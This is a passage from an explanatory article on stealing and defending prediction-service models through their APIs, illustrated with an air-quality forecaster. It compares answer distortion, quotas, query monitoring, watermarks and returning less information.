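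A provider can prevent this by tying the noise to the inputs, so that similar windows get similar errors whenever they arrive. The attacker and the customers might then both get forecasts that are too high on cold, still days and too low on warm, windy ones. Shuffling the queries doesn't remove this distortion, and the attacker needs labels from all kinds of weather to correct it.

### Order Disguise

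Wang and colleagues' strongest defences use knowledge of how the attacker will train the substitute. Order Disguise is for an attacker who fits a polynomial in a single input and lets the data determine its degree. The attacker tries every degree q up to a maximum and chooses the one that minimises

mean squared residual + λ σ̂² q / n

where σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance and λ sets the penalty for extra terms. With λ = 2, this is the Akaike information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models.

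The provider picks a false degree k, at least as high as the true one but below the attacker's maximum, and calculates two patterns of errors from the batch of queries. One is x^k for each query, and the other is the part of x^k that no polynomial of lower degree can reproduce on these queries. The provider scales both patterns to the same length, adds them, and scales the sum to the chosen utility loss. The part that lower degrees can't reproduce makes the attacker choose degree k, and x^k itself makes the resulting polynomial predict badly.

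Suppose the original is 10 + 3x, the queries are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the provider chooses k = 2 with a utility loss of 1. The two patterns add up to an error of about 0.54x² − 0.66:

| Query | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original's answer | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Returned answer | 5.51 | 6.88 | 9.34 | 12.88 | 17.51 |

The returned answers lie exactly on the curve 9.34 + 3x + 0.54x², so the attacker's quadratic fits them perfectly, just as it would if the original were quadratic. Testing the fit on held-out answers wouldn't expose the mistake. Within the range of the queries, the curve differs from the original by at most about 1.5, but at x = 5, outside that range, it predicts 37.9 where the original would return 25.

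The theorem about Order Disguise makes use of this rapid growth outside the queried range. It says that for suitable false degrees k, the privacy level is at least of order k^γ · U. Here γ is a positive constant that depends on how the queries are distributed, and has nothing to do with the γ of correlated noise. The result needs two conditions:

- The attacker's batch is unlikely to contain any of the rare, extreme inputs that dominate the average of the high powers of x. This requires a distribution whose tail falls off quickly, and a maximum degree that grows with the number of queries.
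- The utility loss is at least 2Bqλ/n, where q is the attacker's maximum degree and B is an upper limit on σ̂². Otherwise the penalty for extra terms could outweigh the better fit, and the attacker would keep to a lower degree. With 100 queries, a maximum degree of 4, λ = 2 and B = 1, the minimum is 0.16.

For normally distributed queries, γ can be 2 and k can be 4 ln n. With 10,000 queries, k is about 37, so the attacker's squared error would be on the order of 1,400 times the utility loss. Every other defence in the comparison raises the attacker's error to at most a constant multiple of the utility loss. But this result requires the attacker to fit a polynomial of degree 37 or more, which few people would do for a function of one variable.

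Wang and colleagues tested the defence on the quadratic (2x − 1)². The attacker sent between 20 and 500 queries drawn from a beta distribution on [0, 1], and considered polynomial degrees up to the cube root of the number of queries, or about 4 for 100 queries and 7 for 500. The theorem applies to that distribution only if the maximum degree grows at this rate. Each result is an average over 100 runs, with the error measured on 1,000 new inputs.

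Without a defence, 20 queries were enough to recover the function. Independent noise gave little protection. Long-range correlated noise gave more, but clearly less than a constant offset, which fits the idea that correlated noise mainly disturbs the substitute's average level. Order Disguise was the only defence that made the attacker's squared error larger than the utility loss. Two other rules for choosing the degree gave very similar results.

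In the comparison across numbers of queries, the utility loss was 0.25, which is far too high for a real service. The original model's answers to these queries have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of only 0.097, so the returned answers have an R² against the original of 1 − 0.25/0.097 = −1.6. A customer would do better to always guess 0.4. The comparison at 100 queries is more relevant because it covers utility losses from 0.01 to 1. At 0.01, the returned answers still have an R² of 0.90, so the low end of that range matters most to a provider.

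The same approach works with linear models that have many inputs. In one simulation, the original had 40 inputs, of which only 15 mattered, and the attacker had 50 answers. The attacker used the lasso or the elastic net, two methods that fit a linear model and drop inputs that seem irrelevant. The provider changed the answers to resemble, as closely as possible, ones that the 25 irrelevant inputs could have produced. The attacker selected more wrong inputs and had a larger prediction error than under any other defence tested.

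### What if the attacker trains differently?

Order Disguise depends on the defender correctly guessing the attacker's learning algorithm. In the example with five queries, an attacker who suspects a trick can fit a straight line instead. The line is 10.42 + 3x, which has the right slope and is off by only 0.42 everywhere. The attacker still has to know to choose the line, even though the quadratic fits the API's answers better. But a single label at x = 5 would show which is better, because the line predicts 25.4 and the quadratic predicts 37.9.

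The provider could switch to a distortion that also misleads attackers who fit straight lines, and the attacker could then switch learning algorithms again. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) describe this as an inevitable arms race in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*. The provider is at a disadvantage because it must choose a distortion when it answers, while the attacker can try any number of learning algorithms on the recorded answers afterwards.

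The air-quality forecaster's provider would have to mislead attackers without knowing the size of their neural networks or the loss they train with, and those attackers may have months of labels. Wang and colleagues also analyse attackers who use neural networks and kernel methods, but a defence that works against one network in theory could fail against a differently trained one. The distortion would largely not affect an attack like that of Takemura and colleagues anyway, because it keeps the labels as its training targets.

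### Do attackers and customers send the same queries?

The theory behind Model Privacy assumes that attackers and honest customers both draw their queries independently from the same continuous distribution and send them in one batch. Real attackers can violate each part of this assumption.

Under a continuous distribution, the same query practically never occurs twice, so the theory does not cover averaging repeated answers. Repeated queries are also a problem for Order Disguise, because its errors depend on the whole batch. In the example, the API returns 9.34 for x = 0. If the attacker sends x = 0 again with four different queries alongside it, the answer will usually change, which reveals that the provider is altering the answers. The provider could store the first answer and return it again, but then the errors in the second batch would no longer follow the intended pattern.

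An attacker can also send queries one at a time. The provider then has to alter each answer before seeing the next query, and can't calculate a pattern for the whole batch. Wang and colleagues consider defences against such sequential attacks an important open problem. Many commercial APIs answer one request at a time by default.

Forecasting data don't fit the assumption well either. Neighbouring windows overlap, so they are not independent draws. Customers of a local forecast mostly ask about current conditions, while an attacker wants answers for every season at once.

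Such differences can also help the provider. If only one honest query in a hundred involves an unusual kind of input, a squared error of 1 on those inputs adds 0.01 to the utility loss, as much as a squared error of 0.01 on every input. A provider could therefore heavily distort its answers to jagged, invented windows with almost no effect on customers. This would hinder attackers who generate their own inputs, but not those who submit genuine records from a public monitoring station.

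## What can a provider do besides altering the answers?

A provider can also limit queries, watch for suspicious ones, hide a mark in the model or return less information with each answer. The provider needs to know how well an attacker would copy the model before deciding whether any of these defences is worthwhile.

### What a failed attack is worth as evidence

A provider can't tell from one failed attack that its forecaster is safe. The teacher-bounded loss failed with data from July to September but worked on the same forecaster with other months, and Takemura and colleagues single out October to December as a case where little data gave an accurate copy. The attacker in the failed run also didn't try direct imitation or send any winter queries, and either might have succeeded.

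Liang and Li (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, tested commercial prediction services by varying the attack strategy, the training technique, the design of the substitute and the task. The provider of a forecaster could vary:

- the loss: teacher-bounded, direct imitation with squared error, direct imitation with absolute error, and a mix of labels and answers
- the attacker's data: each of the three full quarters, three separate months, and a whole year sampled every four hours
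- the query budget: 100, 500 and 2,000 queries

With five random starts for each combination, this makes 300 runs. The provider also needs a no-query baseline for each dataset. The runs need little compute because the networks are small. With twenty hidden units, as in the 2020 experiment, a plain recurrent substitute with one hidden layer has only 666 parameters. The provider also pays nothing for its own queries.

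The best attack matters more than the average one, since an attacker needs only one that works. With 300 runs, some will score well by luck, so the provider should use one set of weeks to choose the best attack and another to score it. If that attack reaches an R² of 0.87 and a model trained on labels alone reaches 0.86, the queries add little, and no change to the API would stop this attacker from building a good forecaster.

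Even a thorough test covers only the attacks the provider thought of. Liang and Li also used four years of historical data to track changes in the same services' vulnerability, and such changes are a good reason to repeat the tests. Defences need testing in the live service too. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language-model services, found that researchers evaluate defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they evaluate attacks there.

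### Quotas and prices

Copying a model to save money makes sense only if the queries cost less than the data they replace. The attacker in the air-quality experiment had three months of readings instead of ten. If running a monitoring station costs $2,000 a month, the attacker saved $14,000, and the provider would have to charge $6.55 for each of the 2,136 answers to cancel that saving. At that price, a customer who wants an hourly forecast would pay over $57,000 a year for 8,760 queries. Because the attacker needs fewer queries than an ordinary customer, a flat price high enough to deter the attacker would drive the customer away first.

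The queries would save much less than $14,000 if three months of labels were nearly enough on their own, and the readings in this experiment are free to download anyway.

A quota of 24 queries a day would be enough for a customer with one station. Its effect on an attacker with one account depends on the attack:

| Attack | Queries | Time at 24 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Solving for a linear model with 432 inputs | 433 | 18 days |
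| Copying the forecaster with three months of windows | 2,136 | 89 days |
| Path-finding in a regression tree with 155 leaves | 31,956 | 3.6 years |
| Searching for invented inputs with estimated gradients | 6 million | 685 years |

The quota rules out searches with invented inputs but only delays an attacker who has real windows. The delay is still useful because the station records another 2,136 labels in 89 days, so a patient attacker could get as many new measurements as answers without using the API. But with ten accounts, the attacker would need only nine days to collect the answers.

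### Detecting an attack from the queries

Some attackers invent inputs by moving a fixed distance from earlier ones. In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues look for the regular spacing this produces, on the assumption that distances between ordinary queries roughly follow a normal distribution. Their method processes each account's queries in five steps:

1. Run the model on the new query and find the account's stored queries with the same predicted class.
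2. Record the distance from the new query to the nearest of these.
3. Store the new query if that distance exceeds the class's threshold, which is about one standard deviation below the average distance for the stored queries.
4. After more than 100 distances, remove outliers and calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for normally distributed data.
5. Raise an alarm if the statistic falls below a chosen limit.

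On a digit classifier, this caught two attacks within 40 queries of the switch from real to invented images, with no false alarms. It was less reliable on a traffic-sign classifier, where the limit that caught all four attacks also caused many false alarms when the simulated customer was a car photographing the same sign as it approached. A customer requesting hourly forecasts could trigger false alarms in the same way, because each window overlaps the one before it.

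Even a low false-alarm rate can produce false alarms over a long period of use. If each block of 50 queries has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, as on traffic signs without the approaching car, a customer who sends one query an hour has about a 16% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Only the grouping of stored queries and the thresholds depend on classes. A version for continuous outputs could put all queries in one group or group them by forecast in bands of 20 micrograms. It would also have to rescale the readings so the gas sensors do not dominate the distances.

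A greater difficulty is that the 2020 attack uses genuine windows, one hour apart. If the attacker sends them in order, they are identical to the queries of an honest customer who used the service from July to September, so no test of distances can separate the two. Timing could distinguish them, because the attacker might send all the windows within minutes and request forecasts for hours that the station has already measured. Customers rarely need such forecasts, except to check how good the service is.

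A similar problem arises with classifiers. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that PRADA is insensitive to attackers who query with natural images from a different dataset. An attacker can also hide invented queries among dummy ones, though Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 3 to 10 dummy queries per useful one, depending on the attack. Using several accounts is simpler, because the test starts only after 100 distances. An attacker could divide the 2,136 windows among 22 accounts and never face it.

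### Measuring what each customer could have learned

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that estimates how much of a model each customer could reconstruct. The monitor trains a decision tree on one customer's queries and answers. It then sorts a validation set into the leaves of that tree and calculates how much this reduces entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are. The customer's extraction status is this reduction as a percentage of the reduction from the owner's original tree. If the status exceeds a threshold, the monitor warns the owner.

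Entropy requires classes, but for continuous outputs the provider could train a small forecaster on each customer's queries and answers, then calculate its fidelity R² on held-back windows. A last-value forecast may already score highly, so the provider should measure how much lower the trained forecaster's error is. This would still underestimate how well an attacker could copy the model by combining the answers with labels.

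Kesarwani and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation. For each leaf of the original tree, the monitor stores the lowest and highest value of each input among the customer's queries that reach that leaf. These ranges form a box, and the monitor calculates how much of each class's region the boxes cover. This would work for a regression tree with continuous inputs if the provider weighted leaves instead of classes. A neural network has no leaves, and volume is a poor measure with 432 inputs because a box that spans 90% of the range of every input contains less than a billionth of a billionth of the total volume.

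Unlike PRADA, both methods can combine the histories of several accounts. In one test, ten customers attacked a decision tree. After each had made 1,000 queries, the extraction status was 28% for one customer, 51% for three together and 69% for five. Checking every group of five among 1,000 customers would require training more than 8 trillion trees. The monitor instead builds the group one customer at a time, always adding the one who contributes the most information, which requires training 4,990 trees.

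A high joint status doesn't prove collusion, because five honest customers in different cities could also have one. After 89 days, one honest customer who requests hourly forecasts has the same 2,136 answers as the attacker, and therefore the same status. Takemura and colleagues object that nobody has discussed how to set the threshold. Kesarwani and colleagues suggest using the status to set prices as well. This would avoid a sharp cut-off, but the most loyal customers would pay the most.

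### Can a provider prove that a model is a copy?

A watermark is an unusual behaviour that the owner trains into a model to recognise copies. The owner of a classifier typically picks secret trigger inputs, such as digits with a small white square in one corner, and trains the model to assign them to a wrong class. If a suspect model makes the same mistakes, it is probably a copy. Most such checks count exact class matches, according to *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024).

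Because a forecaster outputs numbers rather than classes, its provider could mark it by training it to forecast 1 microgram more when humidity was higher in hour 17 than in hour 41, and 1 microgram less when it was lower. To test a suspect model, the provider takes 100 windows, swaps the two humidity readings in each and submits both versions. A marked model forecasts, on average, 2 micrograms more for the version with the higher reading in hour 17. If the differences for unmarked models average zero with a standard deviation of 5, the average over 100 windows has a standard error of 0.5, so a difference of 2 would be strong evidence that the suspect model carries the mark.

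The provider would have to test that assumption on independently trained forecasters, since humidity might affect their answers in the same way for genuine reasons. One requirement for a reliable watermark in *DeepTracer* (2025) is that the watermark check almost never succeeds on an unmarked model. For a classifier with ten classes, random guessing gives a rough limit of 10% on accidental matches, but regression has no such natural limit.

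The humidity mark makes forecasts only slightly less accurate for customers, raising the mean squared error from 90 to about 91. But if the answers have a standard deviation of about 30, the mark accounts for only 0.1% of their variance, so a substitute with a fidelity R² of 0.97 could lack it completely. A larger mark would be easier to find in a copy but would make the forecasts worse.

*Watermarking Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Emerging Networked Applications via Activation Perturbation* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests a watermark on a regression task. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have learnable curves where ordinary networks have fixed functions, and the watermark changes the outputs of those curves in the first layer. Lu and colleagues report that it survives further training, pruning (removing parts of the network) and retraining after pruning. These tests all modify the marked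 network itself, whereas a model thief trains a new network on the marked network's answers. The owner also needs access to the suspect model's internal values to find the mark. The results are therefore not evidence that a provider could recognise a forecaster copied through an API.

### Does distillation remove the mark?

Takemura and colleagues argue that an attacker can remove a watermark through distillation. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) explains why this happens with ordinary triggers. In its example, a small network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if they add up to more than 1. The watermark makes it also return 1 whenever the second input is −1. An attacker who queries only ordinary inputs gets an accurate copy, but the copy returns 0 at the trigger because none of the answers reflected the watermark.

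Newer experiments on classifiers support this. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports that the check failed on every extracted copy, across four datasets and several types of model, and that matches were no more frequent than expected by chance.

Jia and colleagues' solution is to entangle the mark with the main task. They add a term to the loss that rewards the network for representing triggered inputs much like ordinary inputs of the target class. The same neurons then handle both, so an attacker who copies the ordinary behaviour tends to copy the mark as well. The table shows how often extracted copies assigned triggered inputs to the secret class, after subtracting the rate for unmarked models:

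| Classifier | Ordinary watermark | Entangled watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing images | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Spoken words (LSTM) | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 7.8% | 18.7% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, the owner could claim ownership of the copy with 95% confidence after querying it fewer than 100 times. Entanglement lowered the original models' accuracy by an average of 0.81 percentage points. *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (2024) claims that suitable triggers can transfer to copies with high probability without extra training of the original model.

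This answers the objection well for classifiers, because the attackers in these tests trained on the original model's answers. The spoken-word result is the closest to the forecaster, but it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. A regression version could entangle triggered windows with ordinary windows that have a similar forecast, but Jia and colleagues tested only classifiers.

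Even a mark that survives direct imitation might not survive the 2020 attack, because the labels it trains on contain no watermark.

An owner can also look for traces of the training data instead of a watermark. Some watermarks do not survive extraction, and *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022) names dataset inference as one alternative to them. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes the method: the owner queries the suspect model with part of the original's training data and tests statistically whether the model is stolen. For a forecaster, the owner could test whether the suspect is unusually accurate on the time windows used to train the original. But an honest competitor's model trained on the same public record would be too, so this test makes sense only for private data.

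None of these methods prevents copying. They can help only a provider who suspects a particular model and can query it. The provider may never notice an attacker who keeps the copy private, to save on query fees or to study the original's weaknesses.

### Returning less

If an API forecasts only nitrogen dioxide instead of all six quantities, an attacker learns nothing directly about the other five outputs. The attacker also cannot extend a record with the model's own forecasts, because each new window needs all six quantities. But the nitrogen dioxide forecast would be no harder to copy, and 433 queries would still be enough for a linear model. Customers who need only that forecast lose nothing, so the provider could let each account choose one or two outputs. However, an attacker with several accounts could still collect all six.

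A provider can also withhold a recurrent network's intermediate predictions. Takemura and colleagues say that an attacker could not have copied the digit classifier with 97.5% accuracy if it had returned only its final answer. If the air-quality forecaster returned a prediction after every hour, an attacker who has labels would gain little, but one who wants fidelity would get 72 answers from each query instead of one. Thirty non-overlapping windows would give 2,160 answers. A provider should therefore return only the last prediction, which is all that most customers want.

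Returning an interval instead of a value may not hide anything. If the service reports a range of 42 to 62 and the forecast is always in the middle, the attacker knows that it is 52. The width also reveals how uncertain the model is. Fixed bands such as 40 to 60 avoid this, but they are a form of coarse rounding and can likewise hide differences between similar scenarios that customers want to compare.

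Returning coarser answers has had mixed results in protecting classifiers from copying. Tramèr and colleagues found that hiding the probabilities made simple models much harder to copy. Juuti and colleagues found that, for neural networks, returning only the class lowered the copy's agreement with the original by at most 3 percentage points, though it made the copy less useful for designing inputs that mislead the original.

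The provider could instead accept only input windows that end in the current hour. An attacker would then get at most 24 different answers a day for each station, however many accounts they had, and could not query winter conditions in July. The restriction would also stop planners from testing scenarios and new customers from trying the service on past data. Publishing an archive of old forecasts would help those customers but give attackers the same answers for free, so the provider would do better to publish its average error for each month.
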